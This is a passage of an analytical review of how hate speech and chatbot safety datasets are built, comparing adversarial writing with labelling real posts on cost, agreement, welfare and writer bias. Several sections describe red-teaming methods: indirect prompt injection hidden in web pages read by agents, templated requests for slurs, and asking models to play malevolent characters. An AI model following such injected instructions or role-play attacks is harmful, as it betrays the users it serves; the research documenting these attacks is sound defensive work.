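Working from real posts changed the kinds of hate in the dataset. Animosity rose from 15% of the hateful entries in the second round to 24% in the third and 29% in the fourth, while threats fell from 8% to 3% and then 2%. These shares don't show how common each type is on the forums, because the writers chose difficult material. The writers could borrow indirect ways of expressing contempt from the posts instead of inventing them all.

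| Round | What the writers worked from | Entries | Entries that fooled the model | Hateful entries that did | Harmless entries that did | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% | Not reported |
| 2 | Assigned strategies | 9,996 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% | 0.815 |
| 3 | Real hateful posts | 9,950 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% | 0.55 |
| 4 | Communities hostile to an assigned group | 10,152 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.52 |

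### Why the checkers agreed less often

From the second round on, three to five other annotators checked each new entry that had fooled the model, and one checked each edited copy. They saw the writer's label and could accept it, reject it or flag the entry. They flagged an entry if they thought it was unrealistic, or if they agreed it was hateful but disagreed about the type or target. An expert reviewed a new entry if two annotators objected to it, and an edited copy if its one checker objected. The experts reviewed 760 entries in the second round, 981 in the third and 967 in the fourth.

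Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.55 and 0.52 in the last two. Vidgen and colleagues point to the larger share of animosity, an implicit form of hate on which people tend to disagree more. As a rough test of this explanation, their error rates for each type of hate can be used to estimate that animosity made up about 9% of the entries that fooled the model in the second round and about 23% in each of the last two. These shares include edited copies, which only one person checked. Still, they suggest that the entries checked by several people contained far more animosity than before, and the share levelled off when alpha did.

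The way the researchers calculated alpha probably made the fall larger. They treated a flag as a rejection, so two people who both considered an entry hateful were still counted as disagreeing if one thought its type was wrong. The line between animosity and derogation is harder to draw than the line between a threat and a harmless remark. Some of the fall may therefore be disagreement about categories that a simple safety classifier doesn't use.

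Real posts could also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to how implicit they are. A writer who adapts a stranger's post may misread it, as a labeller of sampled data may, and the checkers see the adapted version without the original thread. The two explanations overlap because much of the implicit hate also came from the forums. Separate agreement figures for the open insults in each round would help to tell them apart, but the researchers report only one figure per round. A change in staff might also have contributed, since ten of the 20 annotators joined for only the last four weeks, but agreement had already fallen by the third round and hardly changed in the fourth.

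Disguised content causes similar trouble in prompts for chatbots. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset. Among prompts originally labelled safe, they judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones to be harmful, compared with 7.0% of the ordinary ones. The paper attributes the gap to automated labellers that missed disguised intent. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how often people disagree with one another, but it does show that labels need more checking when someone has written a text to mislead.

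An alpha of 0.52 isn't unusually low for this field. Vidgen and colleagues cite 0.45 for a well-known collection of Wikipedia comments. However, their checkers could already see the label they were responding to, which may have made them more likely to agree than people who label from scratch.

### What the four rounds achieved

The share of entries that fooled the model halved between the first round and the last. Most of the fall came in the second round, the first in which the model had been trained on written entries. Edited copies also began to make up half of the data in that round, and the writers had less chance to tune these against the model because they made them without feedback. Vidgen and colleagues argue that the rate may understate the model's improvement, because the writers became more skilled and their entries harder. Because the writers, their instructions and the model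 all changed together, the rate is a poor measure of any one of them. It better shows which kinds of hate remained difficult for the model. Over the whole project, only 18.2% of threats fooled the model, compared with 46.4% of animosity and 55.4% of support for hateful people, groups or events.

The researchers also set aside a tenth of each round's entries as a test set. The first model had a macro F1 of 60.9 on the fourth round's test set, and the final model had 76.0. On the third round's test set, the scores were 66.1 and 75.9. The gain was much larger on the first round's test set, from 44.8 to 92.0, but the writers wrote those entries to fool the first model.

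A model trained only on the first round's entries scored 92.2 on that round's test set but 47.7 on the third's and 52.4 on the fourth's. It had learned from thousands of freely invented entries and recognised little besides other entries of that kind. Half of each later test set consisted of edited copies, which the first round didn't contain. A model trained only on the second round's entries scored 77.4 on the third test set and 74.9 on the fourth, about as well as the final model, which had trained on the public datasets and three rounds of writing. The second round introduced pivots and contrast pairs together, so it's unclear from these scores how much each contributed.

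Accuracy on HateCheck, a suite of 29 functional tests for hate speech classifiers, rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. Each test is a set of short constructed cases that probe one known weakness, such as handling negated insults or harmless uses of profanity. About two thirds of the 3,728 cases are hateful. The model trained after the first round classified 91% of the hateful cases correctly but only 67% of the harmless ones, while the final model reached 95% and 93%. Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier and the best of the four systems that HateCheck's developers had tested, scored 77% overall and 48% on the harmless cases.

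Vidgen and colleagues warn that HateCheck may not be an independent test of their models. The pivots exploit many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so the writers had practised on similar material. Two of the researchers, Vidgen and Waseem, had also worked on HateCheck. The team found 21 matches between the two sets after ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Those are too few to matter in a dataset of this size, but a classifier can still benefit from having seen the same kind of case. The researchers also note that a high score shows only that a model lacks certain weaknesses, and is little evidence of its strengths elsewhere.

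### Giving writers something to start from

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, address the problem that each writer's creativity is limited. They built GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, 42.4% of them hate speech. The writers worked in four rounds, and in three of these the researchers gave them text to check or adapt.

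In the first round, seven annotators invented entries freely, as in the English project. They wrote 2,175 different examples, and the model misclassified 41.3% of the entries. For the second round, the researchers machine-translated the English entries of Vidgen and colleagues into German and ran the model on them. When the model's prediction differed from the original English label, an annotator decided whether the translation still made sense and whether the label still applied in a German-speaking country. Annotators approved 3,996 translations, about three quarters of them hateful. They could also write new entries based on what they had read, but added only 138.

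In the third round, the researchers ran the model on a million real sentences from German newspapers. They assumed that newspapers publish very little hate speech, so most of the flagged sentences would be false alarms. The model flagged 8,056, and annotators checked 3,227, starting with those the model was most confident about. After expert review, only 48 were hate speech. The rest are adversarial examples sampled from real content. Searching newspapers is an easy way to collect harmless text that looks like abuse, but it can't supply the hateful posts that a classifier misses.

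In the fourth round, annotators wrote contrast examples by editing earlier examples to reverse their labels. Each annotator received about 300 examples that the model had misclassified or classified with little confidence. This produced 1,253 new examples, 37.8% of which the model misclassified. Annotators could also dispute a label or flag an unsuitable example. They mostly flagged fragments with no clear meaning, such as one that translates as "She Christmas month". The researchers kept these as harmless examples, since they aren't hate speech.

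The annotators agreed much more often than those in the English project. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.83 and 0.99 for the entries they wrote or edited. Goldzycher and colleagues had told them to write clearly hateful or clearly harmless examples and avoid grey areas. The newspaper sentences were not written to be clear, and an expert disagreed with 40 of the 87 hate speech labels that annotators gave them. This fits the idea that real text is harder to judge than invented text, but the evidence is weak because one annotator gave all the disputed labels.

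Training on all four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on the GAHD test set and the German version of HateCheck. On the GAHD test set, it rose from 62.3 to 82.2, close to the 83.3 that GPT-4 scored with five examples in its prompt. But many of the GAHD test examples were in the dataset because an earlier version of the same model had misjudged them, which lowered the starting score. On HateCheck, which doesn't have that problem, accuracy rose from 76.8% to 89.0%. Performance fell slightly on the test portions of the original datasets, which came from Twitter and newspaper comments.

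To find out which round had helped most, the researchers added 800 examples at a time to the original training data:

| Examples added to the training data | Change in HateCheck accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 (free invention) | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 (mostly translations) | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 (newspaper sentences) | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 (mostly contrast examples) | +1.3 |
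| 800 from all four rounds | +9.8 |
| The full training set, about 7,700 | +12.2 |

The mixture of 800 examples gave four fifths of the gain from the full set. One reason is that the rounds had opposite faults. The translations were mostly hateful, and training on them made the model better at catching hate but more likely to flag harmless text, while the other rounds generally had the opposite effect. But a better balance of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the first round was 46% hateful and the fourth 39%, both close to the mixture's 42%.

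Variety seems to have helped as well. The original model passed only 29% of the HateCheck cases in which someone quotes hate to denounce it. This rose to 43% with 800 freely invented examples, 66% with 800 from the fourth round and 82% with the mixture. GAHD's translations include entries modelled on the pivots, so the dataset shares some of the English project's resemblance to HateCheck. This resemblance probably explains little of the gain, because the translations alone added only 1.2 points.

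Goldzycher and colleagues say their methods also save time, but they give no timings. The claim is plausible, since an annotator can approve a translated sentence faster than she can invent one. Their stronger result is that a classifier learns much more from the same number of examples when the examples come from several different tasks.

### How often writers repeat themselves

The number of exact duplicates varies widely between datasets. The first round of GAHD had 34 among 2,209 entries. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) draws on a public contest in which people wrote innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Removing duplicates reduced the 6,105 collected prompts by 39%, to 3,748. The total doesn't show whether many contestants had the same idea or a few submitted the same prompt repeatedly.

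Searching for exact duplicates also misses the repetition that troubled Vidgen and colleagues, because sentences built from the same template but naming different groups are not identical. In an interview study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner complained that many of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that other projects reuse, differed only superficially. Practitioners who had collected prompts from people interacting with a model attributed the prompts' variety to a diverse group of participants, a range of scenarios and the participants' ingenuity in evading safeguards. One of them added that no such collection could be called representative, because the possible attacks keep changing.

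A program can count near-duplicates by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method in *ExpGuard* while assembling training data for a classifier that screens chatbot conversations about finance, medicine and law. They took prompts from two collections that they describe as human-written and removed those with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to another prompt. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

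| Collection | Prompts before | Prompts after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,007 | 21,734 | 72% |
| HH-RLHF | 42,537 | 6,427 | 15% |
| Both | 72,544 | 28,161 | 39% |

These figures may overstate how much people asked to write harmful prompts repeat one another, because the collections overlap. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists HH-RLHF as one of its four sources of prompts, so some HH-RLHF prompts were presumably removed because Aegis 2.0 already contained them.

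Overlap with Aegis 2.0 can't account for all of the 36,110 prompts that HH-RLHF lost. Even if each of the 21,734 surviving Aegis 2.0 prompts had eliminated a different HH-RLHF prompt, about 14,400 others must have been removed because they resembled prompts within HH-RLHF. The true number is probably much higher, since Aegis 2.0 also drew on three other sources.

Most of this internal repetition probably comes from the way HH-RLHF was recorded. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of a chatbot. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two replies, and each choice became a separate record. A conversation typically produced about four records, all beginning with the same message. If Choi and colleagues used the opening message as the prompt, their 42,537 records contained only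 about 10,600 different conversations. Overlap with Aegis 2.0 could explain much of the further 40% drop, from about 10,600 to 6,427. Aegis 2.0 may also contain repeats by design, because it includes prompts both alone and paired with replies.

Far fewer of the machine-written prompts in the same project were near-duplicates, and 22,182 of 25,193 (88%) remained after filtering. Choi and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 2,646 technical terms, so the list of terms supplied much of the variety, and the comparison doesn't show that language models are more inventive than people. The crowdworkers had no such list, although their supervisors discouraged repetition. A fairer test would count each conversation once and compare the messages that each person wrote. The dataset of Vidgen and colleagues would suit this test because every entry has a code for the annotator who wrote it.

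## What each source costs in money, supervision and welfare

Writing a hateful sentence takes longer than judging one, so a written example costs more than a label. But people who label random posts spend almost all their time on harmless text. Which source is cheaper depends on how many posts labelers have to read to find a hateful one.

### How much reading it takes to find hate

Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.7% of Twitter posts were hateful. At that rate, labellers would have to read about 143 random posts on average to find one hateful post, or make about 429 judgements if three people label each post. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote 22,262 hateful entries. To find that many in random posts, labellers would have to read about 3.2 million posts and make 9.5 million judgements.

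Most projects have much smaller budgets. With 30,000 judgements, three people can each read the same 10,000 posts and will find about 70 hateful ones (between 54 and 86 in 95% of such samples). If keyword searches or a classifier's scores raise the share of hateful posts tenfold, they will find about 700 with the same budget. A tenfold increase is realistic, since OpenAI's active learning pipeline raised the share of harmful text almost twelvefold.

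A team can also save judgements by having one person read every post and showing only the flagged ones to two others. Suppose the first reader flags 2% of posts and catches 80% of the hateful ones. The 30,000 judgements then cover about 28,800 posts and yield about 160 hateful ones, more than twice as many as before. But about 40 hateful posts enter the dataset labelled as harmless, and these are probably the subtle ones that a classifier most needs to learn.

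Sampling real messages also takes some privacy from the people who wrote them. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that people were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that these conversations can include sensitive personal information. The readers were rating the chatbot's replies, but labelling prompts for a safety classifier exposes users in the same way. When 0.7% of messages are hateful, labellers read about 142 harmless messages for each hateful one, so nearly all the users who lose some privacy have written nothing hateful.

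### What a team of twenty writers cost

Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, nearly 50% above the local living wage. Ten people worked for 12 weeks, and another ten worked for the last four. Their hours varied, and the paper doesn't report total hours or total wages. If everyone had worked 37.5 hours a week, they would have worked 6,000 hours and earned £96,000 in total. At half those hours, they would have earned £48,000. Both estimates include the time they spent checking one another's entries.

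For comparison, labellers could earn the same wage and take 20 seconds over each judgement, the middle of the 10 to 30 seconds that professional moderators often have per decision (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*).

| Way of getting 22,262 hateful examples | Posts or entries | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling random posts (0.7% hateful) | 3.2 million | 53,000 | £848,000 |
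| Labelling enriched posts (7% hateful) | 318,000 | 5,300 | £85,000 |
| Writing, if annotators worked full time | 41,255 | 6,000 | £96,000 |
| Writing, if annotators worked half time | 41,255 | 3,000 | £48,000 |

Labelling costs depend on the assumed time per judgement, so random sampling could cost between £424,000 and £1.27 million. Even at the lower figure, it is by far the most expensive option. Enrichment reduces the cost of labelling real posts to about the cost of writing examples. On these assumptions, a hateful example costs the same from either source when about 6% of the labelled posts are hateful, or 12% if the writers worked half time.

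However, a hateful post that the classifier already catches adds little as training data. If the classifier misses one in five of the hateful posts in the enriched sample, each missed post costs about £19 to find. In the written dataset, 37.7% of the hateful entries fooled the model, so each of those cost about £11 even at full-time hours. A sample chosen for its high classifier scores would probably contain fewer misses than one in five, so the saving from writing is probably larger. But annotators fooled the model less often as it improved, and by the last round they needed about twice as many entries for each success as in the first.

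Having annotators write examples takes supervision as well as wages. Each annotator attended an onboarding session, half a day of training, at least one individual meeting and a short team meeting every working day. They also completed a test assignment, received feedback after each round and could message the experts with questions as they worked. The researchers paid the annotators for all training and meetings, but the paper doesn't report how much time the two experts in charge spent supervising.

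The annotators also needed a website that ran the current model and returned its predictions quickly. Vidgen and colleagues say the project would have been impossible without one. To choose the three retrained models, they tried 19 mixtures of training data, and a model took up to about a day to train on eight graphics processors. They don't give the cost of the computing or the website. A team that budgeted only for the annotators' hourly wages would run out of money, especially if it had to build the software itself.

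Supervision also limits how many writers a project can employ. Vidgen and colleagues kept their team small because of the work involved in hiring, training and protecting annotators. As a result, each annotator's habits had more influence on the dataset.

Labelling real text also needs supervision. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that safety data costs substantially more per example to label than ordinary language data because it takes specialised judgement, often from trained reviewers. For their own dataset at NVIDIA, one annotator labelled each example, followed by a quality check and a final audit of a random 10%. This is cheaper than having three people label every example, but it doesn't measure how much annotators would disagree.

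Their project also shows that some kinds of help can slow annotators down. In one arrangement, annotators received a machine-written prompt and a description of an image, and had to find a matching image. In another, they received real images and wrote the prompts themselves. The first was 25–30% slower because annotators struggled to find suitable images, although it had seemed likely to be faster. At an hourly wage, that makes each example 33–43% more expensive. A developer can cheaply find out which version of a task is faster by timing a few people on each before hiring the rest.

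### How pay affects what people write

An annotator paid by the hour can spend ten minutes on one difficult sentence without losing money. Hourly pay doesn't prevent shortcuts, though. Vidgen and colleagues mention no bonus for fooling the model, yet some of their annotators used templates to raise their success rate.

A piece rate, which pays a fixed sum for each entry, gives people more reason to take shortcuts. For example, a writer paid 50p per entry could put each of the 29 groups on Vidgen and colleagues' list into the same template and earn £14.50, almost as much as their annotators earned in an hour. Crowdworkers attacking chatbots have used templates this way, so a project that pays by the piece should remove near-duplicates before it pays.

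A bonus for each entry that fools the model discourages easy entries, but it also steers writers towards the types of entry the model handles worst. Entries supporting hateful people, groups or events fooled Vidgen and colleagues' model three times as often as threats did. With a fixed bonus, writers who noticed this would have had little reason to write threats. A project can set quotas or offer a larger bonus for the types it lacks. It also needs to check each label before paying.

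Most entrants in a prize competition earn nothing. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, that offered $300,000 in prizes in October 2026. Entrants attacked AI agents through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or other content that an agent would read during a task. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

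The company's online community had grown to about 15,000 people. If all of them had entered, the prizes would have averaged $20 per person, so a contest can attract a lot of effort for the money. But it rewards the most successful attackers, whose attacks are likely to be unusually strong. A developer can use these attacks to find weaknesses, but not to learn what ordinary users type or how often anyone attempts an attack.

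Contests also depend on skilled volunteers. When Gray Swan opened its platform in September 2024, the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne, and entrants could usually defeat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacks on agents take much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep people involved. Besides paying prizes, it builds simulated environments for the agents and tests whether an agent could escape from them, which adds to the cost of a contest.

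### Checking that a person wrote the text

People paid to write can now have a chatbot do the work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. Two of the three people Cox spoke to on various OpenAI projects described such dismissals. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it bans language models on its projects and removes anyone it confirms has used one.

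The scale of the problem is unclear because Cox doesn't say how many contractors were caught. One person said that many had been, and the projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Cox also doesn't mention adversarial writing, and much of the work in the article is rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies. But a writer who has to produce dozens of original sentences a day has at least as much reason to use a chatbot.

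Employers have no reliable automatic test for whether contractors used AI in their work. An internal document told the people who review that work not to use AI detection programs, because these were unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of signs such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. It also told them to keep their reasons secret, so that contractors couldn't learn what to hide. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also hinders honest contractors from answering an accusation.

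Even careful reviewers could accuse many honest people. Suppose chatbots wrote 50 of 1,000 entries and reviewers correctly suspect 40 of them. If reviewers also suspect 5% of the other 950, they wrongly suspect about 48, more than half of all the entries they suspect. A record of how each entry was written would be better evidence. A website with a model in the loop can save every draft and the time of each attempt, which would show whether a writer revised a sentence over several drafts or pasted it in whole. Someone could still retype a chatbot's text, so supervisors would also need to talk to writers about their work.

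Undetected machine text could also lead a classifier to treat a chatbot's style as a sign that text is harmless. Chatbots often refuse to write hate, so a writer might use one for her harmless entries and write the hateful ones herself. The entries of Vidgen and colleagues are fairly safe from this problem, because collection ended in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Builders of newer datasets should describe how they checked that entries were human-written, because that label is only as reliable as the checks.

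Labels can be unreliable for similar reasons. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose between replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. A supervisor could check for this by mixing in items with known answers, but not by searching for machine-written text.

### What reading hateful content does to people

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 content moderators at an international company. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression. More than three quarters reported exposure to hate speech, but about a third had also seen child sexual abuse material, so the survey can't show how much harm comes from hateful text alone.

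*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) cites a much higher figure from an earlier survey of 188 moderators, in which 93.1% had moderate-to-severe distress. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% when they summarise the earlier research they set out to replicate, so the higher figure looks like an error or a count that used a different threshold.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 0-to-40 distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. That second group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often, which suggests that avoiding daily exposure matters more than small further reductions. But the survey measured exposure and distress at the same time, so the difference may partly reflect already distressed people finding more content upsetting.

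If daily exposure to hate does cause distress, enriched sampling is worse for labellers' welfare. A labeller who makes 180 judgements an hour sees about one hateful post an hour in a random sample, and about 13 in a sample with ten times the prevalence. Labellers see the same total number of hateful posts to reach a given target, but in a tenth of the time. A project can spend some of the money it saves on shorter shifts.

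### What inventing it does

Annotators who write examples also have to read hate, both in one another's entries and in the posts they study for ideas. In Vidgen and colleagues' study, 55% of the annotators had been targets of online abuse. The team followed published guidance on monitoring annotators' wellbeing, but the paper reports no results from that monitoring.

Pendse and colleagues argue that inventing harmful content carries an additional risk, because people have to adopt an attacker's point of view and take an active part in producing the harm. They have no new data and rely on comparisons with other activities. Soldiers who had killed, for instance, showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers controlled for exposure to violence. In a virtual-reality experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner and showed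 signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only by text. The text version is the closest to adversarial writing, but someone writing an insult for a classifier doesn't have even a simulated victim.

*AURA* (2024) provides more direct evidence. In the summer of 2023, its researchers surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test harmful content, and interviewed 22. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. One interviewee had to immerse themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language. The study found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another interviewee liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they hadn't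 written the prompts themselves.

That relief suggests that inventing examples is a strain in itself, but only a handful of people gave these accounts. The researchers later discussed their findings with 14 workers in workshops. Moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own values, was among the problems that participants agreed with least. But most of them were not red teamers, and only one described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops provide little evidence about writers either way. Pendse and colleagues note that other testers, who took part in Anthropic's red teaming, felt positively about the task.

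Differences in exposure also make comparison difficult. Red teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on harmful content, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40. If writers were less distressed than readers, their shorter hours might be the reason.

Research on readers is further ahead than research on writers. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months while they used a programme of psychological support. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. A study could settle how the effects on readers and writers compare by giving both groups the same questionnaire before they start and at regular intervals, and keeping their hours and topics similar.

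### How employers can protect both groups

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists precautions including content warnings, breaks, mood monitoring and letting people refuse tasks. Pendse and colleagues add methods that actors use to separate themselves from a role. Writers could discuss with colleagues how an attack made them feel, or use a separate computer account for hostile writing. Managers could vary assignments so that nobody spends every day on the same kind of abuse. These ideas take little time to try, since a half-hour discussion is about 7% of a full-time working day, but the evidence for them comes from other professions.

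The evidence for counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress wasn't significantly lower. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed on every measure, so employers should at least make sure that managers can't see what someone tells a counsellor.

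Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions weren't open to workers from outside suppliers. Some data workers have no such support. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on workers in the United States, lists missing mental health protections, low wages and unpaid training among its complaints.

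Some protections for moderators don't suit text. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to the images moderators see. A moderator may still recognise violence in a blurred photograph, but a labeller can't judge a sentence without reading it.

Other protections change the dataset. If writers can avoid topics that upset them, the most disturbing kinds of abuse will have the fewest examples, and the people who know a form of abuse from experience may be the ones who opt out. A project can look for more volunteers, use existing posts or accept having fewer examples. Singh and colleagues use language models to generate examples of harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce.

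## How the size and make-up of the annotator pool bias the data

The people who write and label a dataset can bias it through their writing habits, gaps in their knowledge, and their judgments about what is offensive. If one writer ends her insults with "bless him" and never uses the phrase elsewhere, the classifier can learn to rely on that phrase, which helps only on her entries. A team with no online gamers will write few of the insults that gamers use. If the labellers see nothing wrong with a joke about immigrants, the classifier learns to let such jokes through. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiring a second writer from the same background makes the first writer's style less dominant in the data but adds little new knowledge.

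### How a writer's style gives away the answer

The clearest experiments on style come from outside safety. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT to find the right answers in each of three datasets written by crowdworkers. For OpenBookQA, workers turned scientific facts into multiple-choice questions. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that linked two everyday concepts. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

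When each example included a code identifying its writer, the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help answer it, so the model had presumably learned individual writers' habits, such as making the correct option longer than the others. Accuracy also rose on MNLI and CommonsenseQA, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

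The researchers then removed the codes and trained the model to recognise each dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. For CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. A model can therefore use a writer's habits without being given a code.

Finally, they tested the model on writers whose examples it hadn't trained on. For each dataset, they formed five groups of five less productive writers and used one group's examples at a time as the test set. They compared the model's accuracy on each group with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

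| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share from the most productive writer | 24% | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy without the writer's code | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's code | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen groups (points) | −12.4 to −23.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

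On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by up to 23 points. If the model scored near 52% on the random test sets, it did little better on the worst group than random guessing among four options. That group wrote only about 44 questions, so the size of its fall is uncertain, but even the smallest fall among the groups was 12 points.

A fall like this may be due to the new writers' harder questions rather than their style. When Geva and colleagues held out the most productive writers one at a time, accuracy fell for about half of them and rose for the rest. To separate style from difficulty, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out writer's examples into the training set, replacing an equal number of other examples. This should make the writer's style familiar to the model without making hard questions easier.

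On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for all five writers, so the questions were not hard in themselves. The test can't fully separate a writer's style from subject matter, since a writer may also return to favourite topics. This matters little to a developer, because either way the model has learned something about one writer that won't help it with others.

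On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed when the researchers moved examples, so its writers differed mostly in how difficult their examples were. Geva and colleagues suggest that accuracy was stable because MNLI's 380 writers shared the work more evenly, and because the dataset is so large that no one person's habits affect the model much. The experiment can't show which reason matters more. The task may also leave less room for habits, because workers respond to a sentence that somebody else has written.

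### Counting writers by how much they write

A headcount is misleading when a few people do most of the work. The effective number of writers corrects for this:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is writer i's share of the entries. The sum in the formula is the chance that two entries drawn at random come from the same writer. If everyone writes the same amount, the effective number equals the headcount. Suppose instead that a team of ten has five members who write 18% each and five who write 2% each. The sum is 5 × 0.18² + 5 × 0.02² = 0.164, and 1/0.164 is 6.1, so the dataset has about as much variety of authorship as one that six people wrote in equal parts.

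Geva and colleagues report the shares of the five most productive writers, which puts the effective number of writers at no more than 12 for OpenBookQA, 10 for CommonsenseQA and 67 for MNLI. This number doesn't exactly predict how well a model handles new writers, since the model did better with them on CommonsenseQA than on OpenBookQA, even though CommonsenseQA has the lower upper limit. But it does show when a few people wrote most of a dataset that has many contributors. In the Waseem data, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, so the effective number of racist authors is about 1.02.

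Chatbot safety data is similarly concentrated. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) collected 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's chatbots from 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom wrote about 80% of the attacks. Even if those 50 had written the same amount, the effective number of annotators would be about 77, and it must be lower because their output varied a lot.

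Some of these workers also used templates. They asked the chatbot for an insulting term for a particular group, with the term starting with a particular letter, and then changed the group or the letter. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the piece rate, which was $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations for most of the workers. The effective number doesn't reveal templates, so a team has to look for them separately.

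### Did the hate speech classifier learn its writers?

In the second round of their project, Vidgen and colleagues had ten writers. Their model did well when all ten appeared in both the training data and the test data, but its performance "dropped substantially" when the researchers held out some writers' entries from training. They don't report the size of the drop, but held-out writers supplied about half of every test set in the published results.

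Their scores allow a rough estimate. Besides the test sets, the researchers had development sets for tuning the models, and all the writers in these sets also appear in the training data. The first model was trained only on public datasets, which included none of the writers' entries, so any gap between its development and test scores should reflect how hard the entries were. The final model was trained on entries from the first three rounds.

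| Macro F1 | First model, development set | First model, test set | Final model, development set | Final model, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 94.9 | 92.0 |
| Round 2 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 85.3 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 58.2 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 75.9 |

In the second round, the final model scored seven points lower on the test set than on the development set. The first model had almost the same gap, so the unseen writers' entries were probably harder. In the first and third rounds, the first model scored higher on the test set than on the development set, while the final model scored slightly lower, as expected if it had learned the styles of the writers it was trained on. By this comparison, familiarity with the writers added about six points in the first round, one in the second and ten in the third. The effect for unseen writers alone may be about twice as large, because they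 supplied only half of each test set.

This estimate is uncertain because each set contains only about 1,000 entries, and the researchers used development sets to decide when to stop training, which tends to raise scores on those sets. But it suggests that banning templates after the second round didn't stop the model from learning its writers' styles. A classifier tested only on familiar writers could score several points higher than it would on new ones.

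### Harms that nobody on the team thinks of

People can only write the kinds of abuse they know or can find. Ganguli and colleagues received no attacks that asked for malicious computer code, although their models had trained partly on code and could have produced it. The researchers also attacked the models and found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of that kind. They had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and later wondered whether they should have suggested more.

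Time pressure narrows the range further. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviews several such projects, found that crowdsourced teams typically focused on risks where attacks succeeded easily, so more complex risks may have gone untested.

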